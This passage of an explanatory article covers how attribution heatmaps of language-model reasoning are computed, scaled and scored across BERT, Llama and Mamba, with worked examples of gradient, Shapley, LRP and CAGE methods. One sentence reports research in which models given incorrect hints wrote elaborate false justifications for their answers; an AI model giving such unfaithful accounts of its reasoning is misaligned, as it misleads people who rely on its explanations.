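# Heatmap explanations of language model reasoning: how their accuracy is scored and whether scores compare across architectures

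## What a heatmap of a language model's reasoning shows

A heatmap explanation shades each word of a text to represent how much that word influenced a language model's output. Language models are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. People can't tell why a model gave a particular answer by reading those numbers, so they often use heatmaps instead. A procedure called an attribution method gives each part of the input a number, its attribution score, and a program turns the scores into colours.

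A heatmap may be harder to read than it looks. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) warn in their field guide, *Explainable Deep Learning*, that practitioners can interpret the same heatmap differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it. The meaning of the shades depends on what the model computes, which part of its output the heatmap explains, and how the scores were converted into colours.

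### Tokens, probabilities and logits

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text produced by a program called a tokenizer. A common word is usually one token, while other words are split into several. For example, a tokenizer can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", according to *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an open-source library of attribution methods.

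A language model takes the user's text, called the prompt, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes each step as a classification in which the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary.

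A language model computes its probabilities from logits, the raw numbers that its last layer assigns to candidate tokens. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. With two candidates, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 12 and 10. Some attribution methods explain a logit, while others explain a log probability, which for an answer of several tokens is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Heatmaps of the two are in different units, but the colours don't show this.

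Many current models generate a reasoning trace, such as a worked calculation, before the final answer. The model generates the trace token by token, like any other text, and uses it as input for everything that follows. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a study of which reasoning sentences matter most, points out that each generated token depends on all the previous ones, which makes the computation hard to break into parts.

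### Three architectures

An architecture is the design of a network, not its size, training or maker. Three architectures come up repeatedly in research on heatmaps.

An encoder, such as Google's BERT, processes a whole text at once, so its representation of each word can draw on the words before and after it. BERT learned by filling in masked words. Researchers mostly adapt it to classify texts, and it does not generate a reasoning trace.

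Decoder-only transformers, such as Meta's Llama, and encoder transformers, such as BERT, both pass information between tokens through attention, which computes for each token a set of weights over other tokens. In a decoder-only transformer, each position can use only earlier tokens, which suits the model to generating text in order.

A state space model, such as Mamba, has no such weights. It processes the text in order and updates a fixed-size summary, called its state, at every token. An early word can affect the answer only through what remains of it in that state.

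A model's design matters because some attribution methods use the network's internal parts. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) covers BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, but does not adapt one of its methods to BERT because that would have meant redesigning much of the algorithm. *MambaLRP* (2024) focuses on explaining Mamba-type state space models.

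### What a reasoning heatmap may explain

"Reasoning heatmap" can mean at least three kinds of picture. For example, a model might be given the prompt "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 2. How many are left?", write the trace "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10", and answer "10".

- A prompt-to-answer heatmap colours the words of the question by their influence on the final "10".
- A prompt-to-step heatmap colours the same words by their influence on one line of the trace, say "3 × 4 = 12".
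- A step-to-answer heatmap colours the lines of the trace by their influence on the final "10".

One set of scores can contain all of these. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), another software library, arranges the scores in a table of every input against every generated token. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses larger units, such as sentences, and keeps two tables. One holds the influence of each part of the prompt on each later unit, including the answer, and the other holds the same for each reasoning step. A single published heatmap shows one column of such a table or the sum of several columns.

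Counting influence that passes through the reasoning trace can change which words a heatmap highlights. Walker and Ewetz object that the usual prompt-to-answer heatmap omits this influence and records only direct influence. Suppose, in the pens example, that the answer gets 0.8 of its influence from the trace and 0.2 directly from "How many are left?", and that the trace gets all of its influence from "3 boxes of 4 pens" and "gives away 2". A heatmap of direct influence leaves the numbers in the question white. Multiplying the influence at each step gives those two phrases a combined 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, most of the total.

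Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, does this multiplication over every route from prompt to answer. In one of their arithmetic examples, the useful sentences of the prompt alternate with filler. The direct heatmap missed the first and third sentences, both of which the answer needed, while the CAGE heatmap coloured all the useful sentences and no filler. However, CAGE requires every influence to be zero or positive and the influences on each token to add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz present it as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

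A step-to-answer heatmap also does not show whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues cite research in which models given incorrect hints produced elaborate false justifications. A false justification can still influence the tokens that follow it, and a heatmap that colours it dark would show that influence correctly.

### From scores to colours

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) uses prompt-to-answer heatmaps in which a darker red means a higher score. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", it marks "meaning" and "life" as the words a good heatmap should highlight. Such a set of expected words is called a reference marking. The following invented scores illustrate how an attribution method's output becomes a picture: "what" 0.10, "is" 0.05, "the" 0.05, "meaning" 0.90, "of" 0.10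 and "life" 0.40.

The drawing program has to merge the scores of word pieces into one score per word. Sarti and colleagues use the example of "Explanation", which a tokenizer may cut into "Expl" and "anation". If the pieces score 0.30 and 0.10, the word gets 0.40 by adding, 0.20 by averaging and 0.30 by taking the larger. Arras and colleagues chose versions of their gradient scores that sum correctly from pieces to words, but for some other scores the rule is a convention. The choice of rule matters when two models use different tokenizers. A word may differ in shade between them partly because one model receives it whole and the other receives it in three pieces.

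Scores can be positive or negative, and not every heatmap shows the difference. Miglani and colleagues had a model continue a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, whose interests include golfing, hiking and cooking. The name "Dave" scored +0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking, meaning that it made golfing more probable and cooking less probable. A heatmap with two colours shows this difference. If the program drops the signs, the name gets almost the same shade in both cases. If it sets negative scores to zero, as CAGE does, the name turns white for cooking. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark on image models, drops the signs of all scores before evaluating any heatmap, because some of its methods produce signed values and others only positive ones.

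The last step is to scale the scores, commonly by dividing each one by the largest absolute value in the same map, as *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) does for some of its heatmaps. The strongest word then always gets the full colour. The table applies this scaling to two invented models, model A from the running example and model B, whose raw scores are ten times smaller.

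| Word | Model A, raw | Model B, raw | A or B, divided by its own largest score | B, divided by A's largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| meaning | 0.90 | 0.090 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| of | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| life | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Dividing each heatmap's scores by their maximum makes the two models' heatmaps look identical, with "meaning" in the deepest red in both. This keeps the proportions between scores but removes their overall size. On a shared scale, model B's heatmap would be nearly blank.

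In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in images of damaged barley grains. They recommend a shared scale set by the 99th percentile of all the values, so that a few extreme pixels do not wash out the rest. This assumes that raw values from one attribution method are comparable across images, which may be reasonable for a single classifier. It is a much bigger assumption for two language models. A raw score of 0.09 in one could go with as large a change in the answer as 0.90 in the other, so neither version of model B's heatmap is right by default.

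Some programs do more than divide the scores. *Attention-based Clinical Note Summarization* (2021) reshaped its raw attention scores into a bell curve before colouring a medical record, because they varied little from sentence to sentence. The sentences kept the same ranking, but a clinician would see strong contrasts between sentences with similar raw scores.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In the running example, the two darkest words are the two in the reference marking. Whether that makes the heatmap a good explanation depends on whether it is judged on plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, or on faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to keep this distinction explicit in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020).

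Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between a plausible explanation and an accurate one with a fictional system that draws heatmaps over text. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, since they would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and distrust the odd ones. But even in the sensible-looking heatmaps, the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and mistakes a convincing explanation for a true one.

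A heatmap can also be faithful without being plausible. Suppose the answer to "What is the meaning of life?" depended most on the word "what", perhaps because it signals a question. A faithful heatmap would colour "what" darkest, so it would agree poorly with the reference marking. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-supplied labels. Anyone who could tell by looking whether a heatmap was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, and they would rather have researchers measure degrees of it for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

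### Why anyone would compare models

Dehghani and colleagues applied their method to three older models: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. The heatmaps for Claude 2.1 agreed best with the reference markings. They recommend one of their agreement scores as a diagnostic for selecting models when interpretability matters a great deal. This assumes that a higher heatmap score reflects a difference between the models, but it might reflect only how the heatmaps are scored.

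A hospital choosing between two models to summarise patient notes would prefer the one whose use of the notes it can check. Auditors have a similar interest, and Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that regulators see interpretable machine learning as a way to audit algorithms for safety and fairness. Dehghani and colleagues try a similar check by asking for the meaning of life from men's and from women's perspective. For GPT-3.5, "women" tended to get a higher score than "men", which they take as a sign of asymmetric influence. Either word ought to affect the answer, given the question, so the asymmetry is informative only if the two heatmaps share a scale.

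If heatmap scores mostly reflect the scoring method, the hospital buys a model for the wrong reason, and the auditor approves one because its heatmap happens to highlight words that seem reasonable. A program that coloured the nouns in every prompt without running any model would perfectly match the reference marking for "What is the meaning of life?" and would give every model the same score.

Real attribution methods do depend on the model, but two methods can produce considerably different heatmaps for the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), reports an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). A method may also suit one architecture better than another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the image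 method Grad-CAM ranked first on three kinds of network and last on a fourth, which used a different form of attention. This result may not carry over to text, but it shows how a low score can come from a poor fit between method and network.

Even a real difference between models may not come from their architecture. The three models that Dehghani and colleagues compared are all transformers, but they come from different makers and differ in size, training and other ways. Wei and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, because two of their four reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DS-Qwen3-8B, are counterparts that differ in their training. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average influence of a reasoning step on later steps decreased over the beginning of the trace in DS-Qwen3-8B but decreased little there in Qwen3-8B. It decreased towards the end in both models.

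## How attribution methods work on different architectures

Some attribution methods need only a model's outputs, so they run the same way on every architecture. Others follow the computation through the network's layers, so researchers have to rewrite them for each architecture.

A very small model makes the differences between methods easier to see. It takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and outputs their product, so for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 the output is 6. Language models multiply quantities like this constantly. In attention, for instance, a transformer multiplies a weight by a vector that represents a token. There is no obvious way to divide the 6 between *a* and *b*, because setting either of them to zero would bring the output to zero. The main methods give these scores:

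| Method | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Occlusion, replacing a number by zero | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Linear surrogate, all combinations weighted equally | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Relevance propagation, treating *a* as constant | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Relevance propagation, splitting products equally | 3 | 3 | 6 |

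### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly. A word cannot change slightly, but a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and those can. Gradient × input multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the results:

score of token *i* = ∇ᵢf · xᵢ

Here f is the logit or log probability that the heatmap explains, xᵢ is the embedding of token *i*, and ∇ᵢf is the gradient of f with respect to that embedding. In the product model, the gradient with respect to *a* is *b*, which is 3, so *a* scores 3 × 2 = 6. *b* also scores 6, so the two scores add up to 12, twice the output.

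Gradient × input takes little compute, but it can miss an input's influence. In *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues point to functions of the form log(1 + eˣ). At x = −10 the slope is about 0.00005, so the method gives x almost no credit. Yet raising x to 2 increases the output from nearly 0 to about 2.1.

Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for "no information", to the actual input x:

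score of token *i* = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the product model, the gradient for *a* rises from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5, so the score for *a* is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

The user has to choose the baseline for integrated gradients. Walker and Ewetz take 20 steps from the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because users can't tune such settings without already knowing the right explanation. The end-of-sequence token also has a different embedding in each model, so the same procedure starts from a different baseline.

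### Removing words

Occlusion removes or replaces part of the input and measures how much the output falls:

score of part *i* = f(x) − f(x without *i*)

Walker and Ewetz use three methods that alter part of the prompt and measure how the model's output changes. The first replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence markers and measures the fall in the log probability of the generated text. The second makes the same replacement but measures how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens shifts. The third, ReAGent, replaces the removed text with words that a second language model predicts, which keeps the altered prompt closer to normal text. All three work on BERT, Llama or Mamba without changes. They do poorly when a prompt states a fact twice, because deleting either statement may not change the output, and both statements then score close to zero.

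Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle repetition by considering every combination of words. The score of word *i* is its average effect when added to the other words in every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without *i* of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. In the product model, adding *a* first changes nothing and adding it second raises the output by 6, so its average effect is 3. Even a 20-word prompt has more than a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample.

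Computing Shapley values also requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing a missing feature with reference values and averaging over its likely values given the features still present. The two approaches are guaranteed to give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. For example, if "York" is removed from "New York", a fixed filler word is a very different replacement from a likely continuation.

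### Fitting a simple model: LIME and gSMILE

Surrogate methods alter the input in many ways and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs. LIME, the best known, fits a linear model and gives more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original. With one choice of weights, the same kind of regression produces Shapley values.

gSMILE, the method of Dehghani and colleagues, adapts LIME to generated text:

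1. It makes altered prompts by dropping or replacing words.
2. It computes the Word Mover's Distance δⱼ between each altered prompt *j* and the original. This is the smallest total distance that the words of one text must travel, in a space of word embeddings, to become the words of the other.
3. It runs the model on each altered prompt and computes how far the output shifted, Δⱼ, using a Wasserstein distance. This generalises the same idea to any two distributions.
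4. It gives each altered prompt the weight wⱼ = exp(−(δⱼ/σ)²). With σ = 0.5, a prompt at distance 0.25 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 1 has a weight of 0.02.
5. It fits the linear model h(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … by minimising Σⱼ wⱼ(h(zⱼ) − Δⱼ)², where each z is 0 or 1 and records whether the prompt keeps or alters a word. The coefficients θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the words' scores.

To interpret the sign of a word's coefficient, a reader needs to know whether 1 stands for an altered word or a kept one. Suppose that altering "meaning" in "What is the meaning of life?" shifts the output by 0.90 and that the words' effects add up. The coefficient of "meaning" is then +0.90 if 1 stands for an altered word and −0.90 if 1 stands for a kept word, since keeping the word makes the shift smaller.

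Because Δⱼ is a distance, gSMILE measures how much the output changed but not whether a particular answer became more likely. A name that makes "golfing" more probable and one that makes it less probable could get the same score. Dehghani and colleagues run a significance test with 100,000 random resamplings and exclude altered prompts whose outputs did not shift significantly. But those prompts are evidence that the altered words did not matter, so excluding them could inflate the scores of unimportant words.

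gSMILE needs only a model's input and output text, so Dehghani and colleagues could apply it to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, whose internal values are not public.

### Attention weights

In a transformer, every position computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. Stacking these vectors into the matrices Q, K and V gives the attention weights and the output of one attention head:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √D), output = AV

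D is the length of a key vector. The weights for each position add up to 1, so they look like a heatmap, but each model has many tables of weights. GPT-2 small has 144, from 12 layers with 12 heads each, and Llama-3.2-1B has 512. Walker and Ewetz add the tables together to make their attention heatmaps.

A token with a large attention weight can have little influence on the output, because the weight is multiplied by the token's value vector. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.40. Pramanik and colleagues also note that changing attention weights often makes little difference to the prediction, and that the weights leave out the network's other layers. Raw weights also aren't specific to a particular answer, so a model choosing between "golfing" and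 "cooking" has the same weights for both.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and passes it backwards through the network. Its main principle is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total. In a linear layer, where each output zⱼ is a weighted sum of inputs zᵢ, each input gets relevance in proportion to its contribution:

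Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4, and the output has a relevance of 8, the inputs get relevances of 6 and 2.

Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the tokens. The version of LRP that Arras and colleagues use treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values, and a word gets none for affecting the answer by redirecting attention. In the product model, this corresponds to the row with 0 for *a* and 6 for *b*.

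AttnLRP, a newer variant, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so half of it passes back through the attention weights to the queries and keys. This requires a rule for the softmax function, and AttnLRP uses gradient × input, which does not conserve total relevance.

ALTI-Logit also divides up the logit and treats attention weights as constants. It traces the attention layers' contributions back to the input tokens, but not those of the feed-forward blocks, the layers that process each position separately. If the attention layers contributed 6 to a logit of 10 and the feed-forward blocks contributed 4, the heatmap would divide only the 6 among the tokens.

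| Method | Attention weights | Scale factor in normalisation layers | Feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | constant | constant | traced back to tokens |
| AttnLRP | get half the relevance | constant | traced back to tokens |
| ALTI-Logit | constant | constant | kept as a separate share |

Even with LRP, the word scores add up exactly to the logit only if the network has no biases (fixed numbers that a layer adds to its result), because biases absorb some of the relevance.

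Arras and colleagues show that both LRP and AttnLRP are equivalent to gradient × input on a slightly modified network. The modified network has the same outputs, but the program treats certain quantities as fixed numbers when it computes gradients. For the product *ab*, AttnLRP's rule amounts to writing

½*ab* + ½[*ab*]

where the brackets mark a constant. The value is still 6, but gradient × input now gives 3 and 3. Adapting a method to a new architecture is then largely a matter of choosing which quantities to freeze.

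Transformers also differ in where they apply normalisation, which rescales a layer's numbers. BERT applies it after each attention or feed-forward block, while GPT-2 and Llama apply it before. Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT because the method's derivation depends on normalisation coming before each block and on the model generating text from left to right. They did extend it to Llama, with two changes. Llama uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so the program has to match each head with the right set. The program also has to account for RMSNorm, a kind of normalisation that does not subtract the mean. The most accurate method in their grammar benchmark differed between model families, and they could not explain why.

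### Rewriting the methods for Mamba

Mamba updates its state, h, at every token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Aₜ sets how much of the old state to keep, Bₜ sets how much of the current token to add, and Cₜ sets what to read out. Mamba is "selective" because all three depend on the current token.

To extend LRP to Mamba, *MambaLRP* begins with plain gradient × input and finds three places where it fails to conserve relevance:

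- **The SiLU function**, y = x·σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but gradient × input gives 2.18. MambaLRP treats σ(x) as constant, which restores 1.76.
- **The state update.** Because A, B and C depend on the token, gradient × input counts the token's effect on them as well as its direct effect. MambaLRP treats all three as constants.
- **The gate**, which multiplies the output of the state update by another quantity computed from the same input. This doubles the relevance, exactly as in the product model. MambaLRP treats half of the product as constant.

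Freezing one of the gate's two factors would also conserve relevance, but it did worse than MambaLRP's remedy in the paper's tests. On a small Mamba model that classifies film reviews, plain gradient × input gave scores whose sum was far from the model's output. The sum of MambaLRP's scores was much closer, and biases accounted for the remaining gap.

LRP methods that satisfy conservation can still credit words for different things. In Llama, AttnLRP gives a word credit for changing where attention goes. MambaLRP treats A, B and C as constants, so in Mamba a word gets no credit for changing what the state keeps. A comparison of the two methods' heatmaps would therefore partly reflect these different rules.

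Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, instead split Mamba's output into contributions from individual tokens. Repeatedly substituting the state update into itself shows what token *j* contributes to the output at a later position *i*. For a state that consists of a single number, the contribution is

Cᵢ · Aᵢ · Aᵢ₋₁ · … · Aⱼ₊₁ · Bⱼ · xⱼ

If every A is 0.5 and every B and C is 1, a token three positions back contributes one eighth of its value. These products form a table much like a table of attention weights, and earlier researchers had already used such tables as Mamba's "hidden attention". The tables are difficult to work with because there are so many. Each dimension has its own, and a Mamba-1 model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers with an embedding size of 1,024.

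LaTIM computes one contribution per pair of tokens. In Mamba-1 these contributions are hard to separate, because the model blends neighbouring tokens before applying SiLU, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. For two tokens that each contribute 1, the true value is SiLU(2) = 1.76, while the separate values add up to 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso use the separate values because this gave the smallest error of the approximations they tried. They also offer a version that removes this SiLU and retrains the model, but its heatmaps are exact for the retrained model, not the original.

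MambaLRP is defined only for Mamba-1, while LaTIM also covers Mamba-2, treating that model's extra normalisation layer as a fixed linear operation. LaTIM computes each contribution as a vector, which must be converted to a single number for a heatmap. Pitorro and Treviso tried using the vector's length and two formulas borrowed from ALTI and ALTI-Logit. On a synthetic copying task with Mamba-2, the vector length scored 0.98 at picking out the correct source tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The other two scored 0.85 and 0.87, so the choice of conversion alone changed the score by more than 0.1.

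### Following influence through a reasoning trace

A classifier such as BERT needs one heatmap per prediction, whereas a model that generates text needs one for every token it produces. The usual way to explain a longer output is to score the prompt separately for each output token and add up the scores. This captures the prompt's direct influence on each token but misses its indirect influence through tokens generated earlier.

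To add the routes through the trace, CAGE starts with a table of raw scores from any of the methods above. Each row contains the influence of all earlier tokens on one generated token. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum, which gives a matrix A. It then computes

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct links, A² the routes through one intermediate token, A³ the routes through two, and so on. The sum comes to an end because influence only runs forward in the text.

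If each phrase counts as one token, the pens problem gives a small example with two prompt tokens, one reasoning step and the answer "10". The raw scores below are invented, and the arrows point to the values in A.

| Influence on | "3 boxes of 4 pens" | "gives away 2" | "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 4.5 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.1 | none |
| "10" | −1 → 0 | 2 → 0.4 | 3 → 0.6 |

Judged by direct links alone, "3 boxes of 4 pens" contributes nothing to the answer. CAGE adds the route through the reasoning step:

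- "3 boxes of 4 pens": 0 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54
- "gives away 2": 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

The two scores add up to 1, and the phrase that the direct heatmap left white is now the darker one.

Clipping the negative score changes which phrase ranks higher. If CAGE had kept the −1 and divided the row by its new sum of 4, the two phrases would have scored 0.425 and 0.575. Walker and Ewetz clip because negative values can cancel out or grow unstable as they pass along many routes, and because clipping did better in their own tests. They acknowledge that negative scores can carry real information.

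Dividing by the row sum also has a drawback, because it gives every generated token a total influence of 1, whether the prompt strongly determined that token or hardly mattered.

CAGE also assumes that influence spreads linearly, so the effect of a route is the product of the links along it. Suppose the trace contains the step "Ann has 12 pens" and the answer depends only on the 12. CAGE still passes part of the answer's score back to "Ann" in the prompt, because it treats the step as a single unit. Smaller units would reduce this problem but require more computation. Walker and Ewetz point out that many attribution methods make similar simplifications.

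*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that take images as well as text. Its method, VTRACE, also adds up all routes, but it divides every link by the largest one in the table rather than by the row sum, and a separate setting controls the weight given to longer routes. In one example, a police officer's cap was relevant to the answer. The part of the image that showed it ranked 164th of 176 by direct links, 51st by the strongest route alone, and 2nd by all routes combined.

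VTRACE then puts image and text scores on a common scale. It masks the image, the text and both, and uses Shapley values to divide the total effect between image and text. If masking the image lowers the log probability of the response by 4, masking the text lowers it by 3 and masking both lowers it by 5, the image's share is ½(4 + 5 − 3) = 3 and the text's is ½(3 + 5 − 4) = 2. In this example, VTRACE would rescale the image scores to make up 60% of the total. Yuan and colleagues needed this step because existing methods tended to rank punctuation and answer letters above the relevant parts of the image.

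### Tokenisers, start tokens and chat templates

Two models can split the same prompt into different tokens. Arras and colleagues list vocabularies of 30,522 tokens for BERT, 50,257 for GPT-2 and 128,256 for Llama 3. A larger vocabulary does not guarantee that a word stays whole. In nearly identical sets of sentences, the subject of the verb was a single token 96.7% of the time for BERT, 85.1% for GPT-2 and 89.4% for Llama 3.

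Input length also affects relevance scores, because a method that conserves relevance divides a fixed total among the tokens. The median input in the same study was 28 tokens for BERT and 9 for Llama 3, so a logit of 10 would average about 0.36 per token for BERT and 1.1 for Llama 3. BERT's inputs were probably longer mainly because it received whole sentences, while the other models received only the words before the verb. Arras and colleagues suggest that its tokeniser was the reason.

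Many models also place a special token at the start of every text. In example heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both this token and the subject of the sentence, while AttnLRP concentrated more on the subject. The architecture may contribute to the first token's high score. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) blocked information flowing from chosen tokens to the last position while models completed 672 factual statements. GPT-2 relied heavily on the first position, but the Mamba models did not. Endy and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that the first token attracts attention mainly in models that normalise their attention weights. Because these weights must add up to 1, the model has to assign them to some tokens even when no earlier word is relevant.

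A start token with a high score can make the rest of a heatmap look pale. Suppose the start token scores 2.0 in one model, while "meaning" scores 0.90 and "life" scores 0.40. Dividing every score by the largest reduces the two words to 0.45 and 0.20. If the program leaves out the start token before scaling, they get 1.00 and 0.44, even though the model's computation is the same.

Chat software adds further tokens by wrapping the user's message in a template. The template marks whose turn it is and often includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. Templates differ between models. Gradient methods and LRP score the template's tokens, and if the program hides those scores, the scores of the visible words don't account for the whole output. gSMILE alters only the user's words, so it gives the template no score.

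### What the scores cannot guarantee

Integrated gradients and Shapley values appeal to many researchers because their scores add up to a meaningful total. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that this property does not make the scores a reliable guide to how a model behaves.

Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, meet both definitions.

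The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

Under these conditions, suppose a user looks at a feature's score and tries to work out which of two behaviours the model has near the input, such as whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. Any rule the user follows then satisfies

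specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of ruling the behaviour out when it is absent. A rule with a sensitivity of at least 80% will, for some models, raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time, which is no better than random guessing.

Two models can get the same attribution score for an input but respond differently when it changes slightly. For example, take two models that each have one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 1 at the baseline to 2 at the input, and continues to rise. Model B's output climbs from 1 to 2.5 halfway along, then falls to 2 at the input and continues to fall. A complete method, whose scores add up to the change in output from baseline to input, gives the input a score of 2 − 1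 = 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in the input raises model A's output and lowers model B's. Models that behave identically near an input can also get different scores, so two language models with different heatmaps for a prompt may still respond the same way to small changes in it.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

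Bilodeau and colleagues prove a narrower theorem than Sarpong and Commey describe when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Most methods work for linear models, and a plain gradient correctly identifies the effect of a small enough change. A user can also skip the heatmap and query the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to test whether any of ten pixels affects an output, detecting more than 90% of real effects with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly.

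It is less clear how far the theorem applies to text, because it assumes continuous inputs and none of the experiments used language models. Bilodeau and colleagues do expect the proof to extend to inputs with enough distinct values. The theorem as stated doesn't cover LRP, because LRP divides up the logit itself rather than a difference from a baseline. But the product model has a similar problem without any continuous change. Integrated gradients scores *a* at 3, while removing *a* lowers the output by 6.

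*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, in which scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the product model, *a* and *b* would get a joint score of 6, which would not have to be divided between them.

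## Scoring heatmaps against words people marked

An attribution method always produces a heatmap, but the heatmap can be wrong, so researchers need a way to score it. A common approach is to ask people which words support an answer and check whether the heatmap highlights the same words. Researchers call the words people pick a human rationale. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives "great movie" as a typical rationale for classifying a film review as positive.

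*The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists scores of this kind under plausibility because they compare an explanation with human reasoning. Dehghani and colleagues call their version "attribution accuracy", which readers could easily mistake for a measure of how accurately the explanation describes the model.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

In the running example, "What is the meaning of life?", the reference marking contains "meaning" and "life". The heatmap scores "meaning" at 0.90, "life" at 0.40 and the other four words at 0.10 or less. Many measures need a threshold to turn these scores into yes-or-no labels that can be compared with the marking. At a threshold of 0.5, the heatmap highlights "meaning" but misses "life".

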